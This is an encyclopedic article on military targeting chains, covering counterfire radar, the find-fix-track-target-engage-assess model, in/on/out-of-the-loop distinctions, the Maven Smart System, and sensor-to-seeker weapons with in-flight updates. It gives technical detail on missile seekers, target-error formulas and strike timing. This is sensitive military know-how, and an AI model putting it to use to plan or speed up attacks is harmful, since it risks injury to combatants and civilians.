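# Sensor-to-seeker weapons and the removal of human intervention from the targeting chain

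## The targeting chain and the places where people intervene

A targeting chain, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the series of steps by which an armed force detects a target, strikes it and checks the result. It may take days, as when a staff picks a bridge from a list, or seconds, as when a ship shoots down an incoming missile. Over several decades armed forces have shortened the chain, first by sending sensor data faster to the people who fire, and then by sending it to the weapon in flight, which finishes the attack with its own seeker. In some kinds of combat, people who used to approve each attack now write rules beforehand that a machine applies.

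### From the enemy's shot to the return shot

Counter-battery fire, which the US Army calls counterfire, is fire aimed at enemy guns, mortars or rocket launchers, and it is a compact example of the whole targeting chain. Suppose an enemy howitzer shells a river crossing that an American brigade is using. Some kilometres back, a truck-mounted radar, the AN/TPQ-53, picks up the shell in flight. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 December 2019 SAR* (2019), an acquisition report, the radar automatically detects, classifies and tracks the projectile and works out where it came from. It also predicts where the shell will land, again without a soldier doing the calculations.

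Five soldiers run the radar. Under the U.S. Army manual *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), the operator sends the firing point to the brigade's counterfire operations section and records what was sent. The section has six people: a targeting officer, a senior sergeant, two more targeting sergeants and two specialists. They turn the coordinate into target data and match it to a weapon, using guidance that the commander approved before the fighting. Someone must also clear the mission by making sure no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. The order then goes through the Army's artillery software to a battery, whose crew loads, aims and fires. Afterwards the staff can request a damage assessment.

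In *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, Major Abner Gonzalez (2024), an officer at the Army's artillery centre at Fort Sill, has every radar detection go to a single counterfire headquarters with full authority to decide whether anyone shoots. The Army replaced its 2015 manual in 2021, and Gonzalez works from the newer edition, so the human decision seems to have survived the revision. Gonzalez also describes fast counterfire as a math problem that compares the time needed to locate the gun and deliver the shells with the time the enemy needs to drive away. Every check in the chain uses up some of the time available before the enemy leaves.

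The U.S. Army has two ways to save time. First, the staff can enter zones into the radar's computer before the battle. If the commander has designated a river crossing a "critical friendly zone" and the computer predicts that a shell will land there, the radar generates a call for fire on the enemy gun and transmits it at top priority, unless the operator overrides it. The call is a request to the fires cell, the staff who coordinate artillery and air support, so return fire is not automatic. Second, a "quickfire channel" can carry the radar's detections straight to a battery's computer. The Army requires controls on such a channel so that clearance still takes place.

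### The six steps

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the remark became an unofficial slogan, to which "engage" and "assess" were later added. The six words are now the standard American model for dynamic targeting, which covers targets that are not on the day's prepared list. The middle column below condenses the definitions in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and the right-hand column applies them to the howitzer.

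| Step | What the step does | The enemy howitzer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects something that may be a target | The radar detects a shell in flight |
| Fix | Identifies it and locates it well enough to attack | The radar computes the firing point and classes the projectile as mortar, artillery or rocket |
| Track | Keeps continuous watch on it | The radar follows the shell; it cannot follow the gun |
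| Target | Settles the desired effect and the weapon, checks restrictions, obtains approval | The counterfire staff pick a battery, clear the mission and approve it |
| Engage | Confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator | The battery receives the order and fires |
| Assess | Establishes whether the attack had the desired effect | The staff request a damage assessment |

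People approve an attack in the "target" step and order it in the "engage" step. During "target", the staff also check the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians. The U.S. Air Force warns that this step can be the longest of the six, so anyone who wants a faster chain will look there first.

The steps do not always happen one after another. The crew of an armed drone that spots its own target can find and fix it almost at once, and may then attack without a lengthy approval process. If the sensors lose the target, the staff go back to "fix" or even "find". Allies also divide the chain slightly differently. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) adds a step, "exploit", and Italy attached a note placing positive identification of the target at "fix". The US Air Force also identifies the target at "fix", but then confirms at "engage" that it is hostile.

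The U.S. Army's artillery has its own model: decide, detect, deliver, assess. In the "decide" phase, before any detection, the Army says the staff settle which kinds of target to look for and attack, and where and when those targets are likely to appear. The staff have therefore made much of the choice to hit the howitzer before it fires its first shot. The Air Force's chain starts at detection, which makes this earlier work hard to see.

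### Sensor, shooter and seeker

A sensor is any device that detects or locates a target, such as a radar, a camera or a satellite. A shooter is the crew that fires the weapon, together with its gun, aircraft, ship or launcher. In the howitzer case, the radar is the sensor and the battery is the shooter.

A seeker is the sensor and processor inside a weapon that find the target and steer the weapon to it. An ordinary artillery shell has none. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War as the first guided munition to carry one. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then picked up the noise of a ship's propeller with two underwater microphones and steered toward the sound. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and chosen to attack it, so the seeker only corrected their aim. Some guided weapons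 have no seeker in this sense. A satellite-guided bomb, for example, flies to a coordinate and hits whatever is there.

### Four acts that people confuse

Human intervention means an act by which a person can approve, change or stop a particular attack. The attack must be a particular one, so an officer who draws a zone on Monday does not thereby intervene in Tuesday's attack on a gun that nobody had seen when the zone was drawn. An operator who watches the attack on a screen without the means or the time to affect it does not intervene either.

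The definition does not cover how well the person acts. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explicitly fictional account of a strike, an analyst has three minutes to review a machine's evidence against a man. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the software's suggestion. This is still a human intervention, but a bad one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias calls for different remedies from the absence of a person.

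"A human made the decision" can refer to any of four acts:

- **Choosing the target.** Someone settles on this howitzer, out of everything the sensors have reported, as the thing to hit.
- **Approving the attack.** Someone with authority agrees to strike it now, with this weapon. In Gonzalez's account the counterfire headquarters does so.
- **Being able to stop it.** Someone can still halt the attack once it is under way. The radar operator can override the automatic request, and the battery can hold its fire. After the shot, nobody can recall the shell.
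- **Writing the rule.** Someone sets the conditions that a machine will later apply. For the radar's zones this is the work of the targeting and counterfire officers, under the commander's guidance.

Choosing, approving and stopping each concern one attack, while writing a rule affects every future attack that fits it, and the rule's author may not be involved when those cases arise. A rule that lets a machine proceed whenever stated conditions are met is an advance permission. The critical friendly zone is a limited example because it only permits the radar to send a request, but the same kind of rule could permit a machine to fire.

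People also act under rules set in advance. The U.S. Air Force may delegate the authority to engage to an aircrew, along with criteria the crew must confirm are met before releasing a weapon. But the crew still looks at the particular case and can decline, so a person can still intervene. A machine with advance permission checks only the conditions that people thought to specify.

Rules can also keep people from hearing of a case at all. A "censor zone" makes the radar ignore everything fired from a given area, normally so that it does not report friendly guns as hostile. The radar will also ignore an enemy gun in that area, even one shelling a unit in a critical friendly zone, and because it reports nothing, nobody has the chance to overrule it. The U.S. Army therefore urges great care in using censor zones.

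### In, on and out of the loop

People debating automated weapons usually classify them by where a person stands relative to a "loop" of machine action. Scharre and Horowitz give the common definitions. With a person *in the loop*, the machine performs a function, then waits for human input before continuing. With a person *on the loop*, the machine continues by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. With people *out of the loop*, the machine performs the function by itself and nobody can intervene.

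They add that the label "out of the loop" means nothing until one names the function, which public argument often fails to do. A landmine and a toaster both work without human involvement once someone has set them, but they perform different functions.

The howitzer case illustrates this. People are in the loop for the decision to attack, because the mission waits for the headquarters. They are on the loop for the call for fire from a critical friendly zone, because the radar transmits unless the operator overrides it. They are out of the loop for detections inside a censor zone. If the battery fired a shell with a seeker and no data link, they would also be out of the loop for the last seconds of steering, though a person had chosen the target. Defenders and critics of this system could therefore truthfully describe it as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" respectively, but neither label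 would be very informative.

Specialists disagree on the labels even for systems that do the same job. Scharre and Horowitz place automated air defences such as Patriot and the Goalkeeper gun on the loop, because controllers watch them work and can shut them down. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) puts two comparable defences, the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, out of the loop, on the grounds that no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. It treats the difference between "on" and "out" as a matter of degree. The two works also use "semi-autonomous" differently. Scharre and Horowitz apply it to a machine that waits for a person, while *Warfare* applies it to a machine that a person supervises.

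The disagreement is mostly about whether it is enough for an off switch to exist or whether someone must also be able to reach it in time. Scharre and Horowitz concede that controllers may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the system from operating further. The emphasis on usable time in *Warfare* is therefore a better guide to whether people can intervene in a particular attack. But it obscures the fact that a crew that can shut the machine down after one mistake may still prevent the next.

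### Why the munition alone settles little

Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon system to include the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links, even when these sit on several different vehicles. This breadth matters because who decides what often depends on parts of the system that are far from the munition.

A change in procedure can shorten the path from detection to shot while the radar, gun and shell stay the same. Under centralised control, the brigade's staff can make sure that both ground and air are clear before anyone fires. Under decentralised control, the U.S. Army pairs a radar directly with a firing unit, and the counterfire section monitors the radar without controlling it. Clearance then depends more on procedures agreed beforehand.

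Procedures matter even more once the weapon has a seeker. Some air-to-air missiles lock on only after launch and carry no data about which aircraft the pilot meant to hit. The missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot controls what it hits by launching it so that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A technical examination of the missile would show that it selects its own target, but would not reveal the tactics that constrain it.

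Sensor errors can undermine an approval even when nobody has been removed from the chain. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) tested the AN/TPQ-53 counterfire radar for a month in Arizona in June 2015, with crews firing 1,542 projectiles. In two of its modes, the radar kept within the permitted rate of one false target per twelve hours. In its short-range mode, it averaged 6.6 per twelve hours, and during one 1.8-hour stretch it reported 23 guns that did not exist. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) records that the operator could not tell these from real ones. The Army planned software fixes, so these figures describe the radar as it was in 2015. The general weakness is that an officer who approves return fire on radar data alone is approving only a coordinate, so even a conscientious officer can have the battery shell an empty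 field.

How long a person can intervene depends on the weapon's communications link. A cruise missile may fly for hours, but without a link no one can intervene after launch, even if the situation at the target changes. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk has a link, so its controllers can send it to a different target in flight.

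## Sensor-to-shooter: sending the data faster to the people who fire

A sensor-to-shooter arrangement sends sensor data to a crew, which decides to fire or carries out an order to fire. The brigade's counterfire chain, from radar to battery, is an example. An armed force can speed up such a chain by changing how messages pass from the sensor to the crew and how people read, retype and approve them, without buying better guns or more advanced shells.

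### The Scud hunt of 1991

The US Air Force's interest in this kind of speed owes much to a failure in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired at least 88 Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and the Arabian Peninsula. The missiles were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but if Israel had counter-attacked, the Arab states could have left the American-led coalition. Commanders therefore diverted aircraft to hunt the launchers, large trucks that could come out of hiding, fire and drive away.

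Coalition aircraft circled over the suspected launch areas around the clock. When a satellite detected the flash of a launch, the report went to the air command centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and finally to a strike aircraft, according to The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is*. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire, but the Iraqis had learned to do it in under half an hour, according to Rosenau (2001), *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*.

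The hunt for Scud launchers seems to have achieved very little. Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, counts 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets, about 15 per cent of them against launchers in the open. Aircrews and special forces claimed some 100 kills, but Kipphut, an Air Force intelligence officer, found no technical evidence that they had destroyed any mobile launchers.

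Delay only partly explains why aircrews struggled to hit Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) attributes the problem to finding a launcher taking longer than the Iraqis needed to "shoot and scoot". But Rosenau reports that aircrews on patrol saw mobile launchers with their own eyes 42 times and could fix the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times. A faster message would not have helped in the other 34 cases, since the crew had already seen the launcher. On the aircraft's infrared and radar sensors, a Scud launcher looked almost exactly like any other truck. The Iraqis also used convincing decoys and fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night.

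Kipphut puts much of the blame on planners, who gave the Scuds a low priority and expected one to three hours' warning of each launch. So the episode is decent evidence that the Air Force needed faster data, and at least as good evidence that it needed better sensors. The Air Force pursued both.

### Jumper's ten minutes

General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, supplied the slogan around 2000 when he challenged the Air Force to destroy fleeting targets "in single-digit minutes". He made this a top priority after becoming chief of staff in September 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) gives the goal as ten minutes or less from the moment a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it. A year later the same magazine described the goal as striking the target in under ten minutes, which is harder because the attack must also fit within that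 time.

For comparison, the magazine described a recent success in Afghanistan. A forward air controller, a soldier who directs air strikes from the ground, saw Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge, measured their position with a laser and passed the coordinates to the theatre command centre. A B-52 above the clouds bombed them 19 minutes later. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because the target was in plain view and the controller was close enough to identify it and already had authority to call strikes on tanks in that area.

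That authority probably mattered more than any radio. Three years earlier, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, more than a dozen nations had a vote on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average. A faster data link could do little to shorten that process. Major General Daniel Leaf, who was in charge of the Air Force's operational requirements, told the magazine that the service had to work on the approval process as much as on the technology. Leaf wanted rules of engagement and a clearing process in place before the aircraft took off. If an aircraft was on hand and its pilot was authorised to strike, Leaf said, the delay could fall almost to zero.

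Besides the wait for permission, it took time to work out the precise coordinates that satellite-guided bombs need. Intelligence, space and communications staff each kept their own systems and ways of presenting data, which slowed the flow of information between them. Distance also limited how quickly a target could be struck. If the nearest aircraft was 20 minutes away, Leaf observed, "all the data links in the world" would not produce a nine-minute kill chain. Jumper addressed the distance problem by arming the Predator, a surveillance drone, with Hellfire missiles, so that one aircraft already over the target carried both the sensor and the weapon.

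### What the machines took over first

Machines first took over clerical work, such as relaying the details of a target. Leaf illustrated the gain with two training flights made shortly after the Kosovo war. In the first, British Harrier pilots had to find a target from spoken directions, working from large landmarks down to small ones. They needed about ten minutes just to see it. In the second, American F-16s carried a basic data link that sent the target's heading, distance, elevation and description straight to the cockpit, and their pilots found the target and attacked in less than a minute. The comparison is anecdotal, since the aircraft and crews also differed, but the link clearly saved time by replacing the spoken directions.

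Leaf argued that links between machines leave a person "free to do much more important things that the machines can't do", such as avoiding being shot. People have since stretched this modest argument about a busy pilot's attention into a general claim that machines can handle the paperwork and leave humans more time for judgement.

The argument for sending data faster holds up well when the work being automated is clerical. Copying a grid reference from one screen to another requires no judgement, and a tired sergeant can get a digit wrong. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the Pentagon as still trying to move away from having staff re-enter data by hand from one system into another.

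But the boundary between relaying information and interpreting it is not always clear. In Afghanistan, the Air Force sent live video from Predators directly to AC-130 gunships. The crews could study the area on the way and start firing on arrival, instead of first making a couple of preparatory passes. Before the link existed, the same intelligence would have gone through analysts at an air operations centre or even in the United States. Removing them saved time, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes, but it also meant that fewer people looked at the video before the gunship fired.

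A second problem with the argument is that commanders may use the minutes saved to shoot sooner, which leaves nobody more time to think. General Mike Murray, who ran the US Army's modernisation command, described this prospect in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. He said that in Afghanistan a military lawyer always stood at the map board and had a say when commanders discussed a strike. He expected such discussions to be "few and far between" in a faster war, and offered no replacement for them.

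### From a chain to a network

Under Jumper, the Air Force mostly improved particular links, such as drone to gunship or controller to bomber. The later aim was to connect any sensor to any weapon. The Pentagon has pursued this since 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, with "Combined" added to the front of the name to include allies. It is a concept and a collection of projects, not a single system.

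In a chain, a given sensor reports to a given user, who passes the target to a given weapon. In a network, which enthusiasts call a "kill web", many sensors feed a shared pool of data that any authorised user can draw on. Eshel's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* describes a US Army trial in 2021 that connected 15 sensors and 19 weapon systems. Joining every sensor separately to every weapon would take 285 links, each with its own translation between data formats. Connecting them all to one pool takes only 34 links. A network can also compare several sensors' reports of the same object and route around a sensor or weapon that drops out.

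That trial was part of Project Convergence, a series of Army exercises that began in the Arizona desert in 2020. Eshel describes the four programs involved. Rainmaker translated the sensors' data into a common form, and Prometheus searched the data for targets. Firestorm matched each target with weapons, based on their location and condition, and presented dozens of possible combinations to the commander. Once the commander had picked one, SHOT sent the order to the chosen weapon and released the others for different missions. Prometheus then assessed the damage.

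Eshel writes that the whole sequence took only a few seconds. A commander probably could not weigh dozens of options in that time. Either the few seconds did not include the commander's choice, or the commander was mostly accepting the option at the top of the list.

The best-known figure from these trials is Army officials' claim that the 2020 exercise cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that this time was measured from the collection of the data to the order to engage, and that it depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, Murray gives a similar figure for Army experiments, but measures to the moment the artillery opens fire. Neither figure includes the shell's flight time. Murray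 added that tens of minutes had probably been acceptable against an enemy like Iraq.

The Army's demonstration for its leaders that September did not run smoothly either. In *Lessons learned*, Roque, who watched it for the defence publication Janes, reports multiple misfires and network trouble. The 20 seconds was what the equipment could do on a good run at a test range, with no real enemy jamming the radios. According to Murray, a person still approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns.

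### How Maven works

The Maven Smart System is the most developed sensor-to-shooter system now in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Its main builder is the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and rapid growth since. American forces used the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

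Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked at the edge of a wood. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals and puts them on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software searches the pictures for military objects and draws a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen. No person has made a decision yet, but the software has already picked the launcher out of more imagery than any staff could examine.

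Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery officer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), explains that Maven then combines the reports on each object and scores them, partly by machine learning and partly by fixed rules. This produces a queue of targets in order of priority, each with a partly completed file. An analyst opens the file and checks whether the object in the yellow box is a rocket launcher.

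If it is, the user asks what could hit it. A second algorithm lists the available aircraft and launchers and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval as a digital form in Maven. Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system, that this workflow follows accepted Army doctrine. The approved order then goes to the firing unit, and after the unit fires, analysts use the same system to assess the damage.

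In one long-distance exercise, the corps's staff sent targets to an artillery brigade's fire-control computer at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds at them, according to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The corps also reported that it could complete the approval process for a sensitive target within two hours. That is fast compared with Kosovo, but several hundred times longer than the 20 seconds recorded in the desert.

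People therefore still choose the target and approve the attack, but the queue affects what they choose from. An object that the software scores low may wait so long that no analyst opens its file, and an object that the software fails to recognise never enters the queue. As with the radar's censor zones, analysts can't overrule the software's decision about an object they don't know about.

Ezekannagha also writes that Maven can either present its nominations to operators for validation or send them to fire-control systems. A nomination is not an order to fire, and Ezekannagha states that the Army does not intend Maven to be an autonomous weapon. Still, the existence of both options suggests that the human check depends as much on how a unit sets up its procedures as on the software.

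Since then Palantir has added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts can question the data in ordinary English, and the software can suggest courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency that handles the Pentagon's satellite intelligence credited these models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its evidence covers speed, volume and staffing but doesn't compare mistakes before and after, so it doesn't establish that rigour is maintained.

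### Twenty people and two thousand

In the most quoted comparison involving Maven, Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used the system in exercises to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

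Both CSIS and Ezekannagha repeat the comparison, so it can look better supported than it is. It comes from Probasco's research, which drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors involved with the system, a visit to one development exercise in June 2023, and public documents. Probasco was studying how the Army built Maven, and considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. The comparison includes no definition of "performance" and no error rate. It also compares staff working on practice targets in an exercise with staff in a war, where Iraqi crews were trying to deceive them.

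It does show, fairly convincingly, how much of the old work was gathering and moving data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that before such tools staff spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are his recollection rather than measurements. The Pentagon's chief AI officer similarly described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If these accounts are even half right, an army could do without most of a targeting staff and lose little analysis.

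Whether the remaining 20 have more time for judgement depends on how many targets they get. Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco gives this as a goal for firing units generally. If a cell of 20 had to meet it alone, with each person deciding separately and without a pause, each decision would get 72 seconds. That might be enough for a tank in an empty desert, but it would not be enough for a truck beside a block of flats. Automation bias also becomes likely at that kind of pace.

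### The distance still to go

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill, argues that the seamless connection of any sensor, decision-maker and weapon remains "more a guiding vision than an operational reality". The study, which the London defence institute RUSI published in August 2026, acknowledges real progress in Ukraine and in the Iran war. Its funders included Thales and Leonardo, which sell military electronics, so its scepticism does not appear to reflect their commercial interests.

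The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reached a similar view, finding that six years into the joint command-and-control effort, the services were pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. The Army's next attempt is a battlefield network called Next Generation Command and Control, which soldiers tried out at a Project Convergence exercise in California in July 2026. A month later, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better information on the network's schedule and cost.

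Some of the obstacles are technical. Enemies jam radio links, and Eshel warns that units must be able to fight when cut off from the network. He also says that putting two officers in one room sometimes fixes a delay better than automation does.

Tollast and colleagues focus more on the people involved. Intercepted radio signals can reveal hundreds of possible targets, but a signal may come from a decoy or from a headquarters in a residential street. Staff then need a second sensor to check the target, and other units want the same sensor. Decisions on many targets therefore take several stages, which limits how much the process can speed up. In a large war, ministers and senior commanders will also have to let junior officers approve most strikes, and Tollast and colleagues doubt that these leaders are used to the idea.

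Britain is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web, with "automation by default, human by exception" as a stated principle. Another principle is that legal, ethical and security checks must speed up operations, not constrain them. The authors reasonably object that checks add steps, which take time. A check might still save time overall if it prevented a wasted strike, even though the check itself takes time. They also describe a case that the British plans might allow, in which a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. They count this as a kill chain with no human involvement, though in a sensor-to-shooter arrangement soldiers at the guns would still have to act on the coordinates.

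In a recent US exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, soldiers trained with the Air Force to load a truck-mounted rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploy it quickly, while Maven sent them targeting data. Software could have done almost everything that was done to the data before it reached them. The launcher still had a crew, though. In a real attack, they would have to receive the target, set up and fire, and they could hold their fire if someone called to say the target was wrong.

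## Sensor-to-seeker: sending the data to the weapon

An ordinary guided rocket flies to the coordinates its crew entered before launch, and it misses if the target has since moved away. Better information that arrives after launch usually comes too late to matter. In a sensor-to-seeker arrangement, an outside sensor keeps sending data to the weapon in flight, and the weapon's own seeker completes the attack.

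The phrase "sensor-to-seeker" is rare. The nearest official term seems to be "Sensor to Weapon" targeting, used in *Net Enabled Weapons (NEW) Support to ASuW* (Kelly, 2012), a US Navy briefing about attacks on ships. A surveillance or command aircraft sends target data directly to the weapon, so the crew that launched it can "launch and leave". The idea is older than the Navy's term. *Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation* (Cannon, 2004), a briefing from the US Army's tactical missiles office, has a drone pass a target to a missile's seeker and calls this a "sensor to sensor handoff". *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, 2005), from the British defence company QinetiQ, treats the seeker as the last element of an information chain that begins with long-range surveillance.

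### One attack, step by step

Suppose a surveillance aircraft is tracking an enemy warship, and a fighter 150 km from the ship carries a missile with a data link and a seeker. A commander approves the attack and the pilot launches. The missile's seeker can't detect the ship yet, so the missile flies toward where the ship will probably be, navigating by satellite and by instruments that measure its own motion. Engineers call launching before the seeker has locked on to a target "lock-on after launch". With lock-on before launch, the pilot aims the seeker at the target and can check what it has locked on to before releasing the missile.

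The surveillance aircraft sends the missile in-flight target updates. An update may give a newer position for the same ship or assign the missile to a different one. The Navy calls the surveillance aircraft a "third party" because another aircraft launched the missile, and that aircraft may already be on its way home.

The seeker switches on near the ship's expected position. Cannon describes the sequence for a missile whose seeker combines a radar with an infrared camera. The radar starts first, and software ranks its detections by how well they fit the target's expected position and speed. Then the camera joins in, and the software works out which object looks most like the target. The missile selects what it will hit at this step. The camera then guides the missile to impact, with the radar as a backup.

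Britton and colleagues proposed a more careful way of matching the target. The surveillance network lists the objects in the area, with the position and size of each and the likely error in those figures, and marks one object as the target. The missile receives the list before or after launch. The seeker then produces its own list, and software compares the two to find the object most likely to be the marked one. The surrounding objects help because a launcher parked between two lorries may be easier to recognise by its position in the group than by its blurred outline.

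The QinetiQ researchers expected that rules of engagement would come to require the seeker to hit "the nominated target", not just "a valid target". The distinction matters to anyone who approves attacks. If an officer approves a strike on one launcher and the missile hits another, nobody approved the attack that took place, even if both launchers were lawful targets.

Britton and colleagues' software also calculates a confidence score for the match, which they suggest using in the final decision to attack. A controller who reads a low score and calls off the missile has intervened, but a missile that checks the score against a minimum somebody set the week before is acting on permission given in advance.

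While the missile is in flight, a controller can correct its aim, switch it to another target or abort the attack. The controller can no longer intervene once the link fails or the missile is too close to turn away. In practice the limit may come sooner, because a person needs several seconds to notice a mistake and react. The seeker selects its target near the end of the flight, so people have less time to correct that choice than any earlier one.

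How much a person can do also depends on the outside sensor. In one of Cannon's examples, a soldier keeps a laser spot on the target for the missile to follow, and Cannon describes the human as in the loop until impact. In another, a drone supplies the update and the seeker finds the target by itself. Cannon says that in this case "Man is out of the Loop after missile launch," except at the drone's ground station.

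### How far a target can move

Updates during flight reduce the area a missile may have to search for a moving ship. A ship at 30 knots covers about 15.4 metres a second, so it can move about 9.3 km during a ten-minute missile flight. A missile that relies on the ship's position at launch may have to search anywhere within that distance. If an update arrives 20 seconds before the missile does, the ship can have moved only about 310 metres from the new position.

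The area the seeker has to search shrinks much faster, because it is proportional to the square of the distance. It falls from about 270 square kilometres to 0.3, a factor of 900. In a strait with one other ship for every 50 square kilometres, the larger circle would contain about five ships besides the target, and the smaller one would probably contain none. A late update can therefore make the missile much less likely to hit a ferry, even if the seeker is poor at telling ships apart.

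These distances are upper limits. A ship on a steady course is fairly predictable, and the missile can aim ahead of it. The harder problem is error in the prediction, for which Cannon gives a formula:

total error = √[location error² + (speed error × time)² + delivery error²]

Location error is the error in the sensor's estimate of the target's position, and speed error is the error in its estimate of the target's speed. Delivery error is the distance by which the missile misses its aim point. The formula multiplies speed error by time because its effect grows the longer the missile has to rely on the prediction.

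In Cannon's example, a soldier spots a vehicle moving along a road about 40 km from the launcher. The location and delivery errors are 10 metres each, and the speed error is 1.2 metres per second. Command and launch take 20 seconds each and the flight takes 240, or 280 seconds in all. The total error is 336 metres. For a parked vehicle it would be only 14 metres, so almost all of the error comes from the delay. With the same sensor and missile, fresh data 20 seconds before impact would reduce the error for the moving vehicle to about 28 metres.

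The seeker in this example can search an area more than 900 metres across, so it would probably find the vehicle even with the 336-metre error. A weapon needs a better seeker when the data is older.

The update still has to come at the right time. Britton and colleagues point out that if it comes too early, the target will have left the search area before the missile gets there, and if it comes too late, the missile will have flown past. If a seeker can search out to 2 km from the expected position, a ship at 30 knots could leave that circle in about 130 seconds, so the last update must be more recent than that.

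Cannon concluded that sensors and navigation were already so accurate that most of the room for improvement lay in reducing delay. The slides also state that "the more human intervention" there is in command, the longer the delay. Cannon thought the Army could automate the choice of weapon for each target, but that a person would more often need to check the rules of engagement, civilian harm and friendly troops case by case.

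In-flight updates weaken this argument for hurrying people, because the error then depends on the time since the last update rather than the time since somebody first saw the target. An officer could spend two extra minutes checking whether the vehicle is a launcher or a fuel lorry, and the missile would still arrive with recent data. The target might fire or hide during those two minutes, but the delay would reduce accuracy much less than it would for a missile that receives no updates. Commanders could therefore choose to use the same equipment to allow slower approvals.

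### Moving targets and bombs without seekers

The weapons in the first American trials had no seeker and relied on updates instead. Before these trials, according to the National Academies' naval study *Weapons*, the US Navy could effectively destroy moving targets only with aircraft whose crews guided the attack from close range. The study calculated that a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h would move about a kilometre during the flight of a weapon launched from 30 km away.

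DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Affordable Moving Surface Target Engagement (AMSTE) to hit moving vehicles with cheap guided weapons. Radars on two or more aircraft tracked a vehicle and relayed its position to the weapon in flight. One radar could not locate the vehicle precisely enough, so engineers had to combine measurements from different directions, according to Sandia LabNews' *Two Sandia teams play key roles in AMSTE tests*.

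Two companies competed in the first tests in August 2001. Raytheon's team fired a modified missile at a remote-controlled dune buggy in California. Sandia LabNews reports a bull's-eye, but also reports that the missile "came very close" and that the customer considered this a direct hit. Northrop Grumman's team hit a remote-controlled van in Florida, on 28 August according to the company's announcement (Northrop Grumman, 2001). Northrop Grumman won the contract for the next phase.

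A year later, the team adapted the JDAM, a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. DARPA (2002) describes how a fighter dropped an inert 2,000-pound bomb from 20,000 feet towards a column of vehicles moving at 18 mph. A Joint STARS aircraft, which tracks ground vehicles by radar, sent corrections to the bomb as it fell. The bomb landed within 10 metres of its target, which met the programme's accuracy goal.

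The September trials were harder. A fighter dropped two bombs at two vehicles in the same convoy, and the surveillance aircraft steered each bomb separately. According to a second release, DARPA (2002), one bomb passed within feet of its vehicle and landed about five metres beyond it, while the other missed by 10 to 13 metres. On the same day, another fighter released a JSOW glide bomb from about 65 km away at a tank driving through traffic. The bomb hit the tank and knocked off its turret. It received its updates over Link 16, a standard military radio network, which showed that a moving-target weapon did not need its own radio system.

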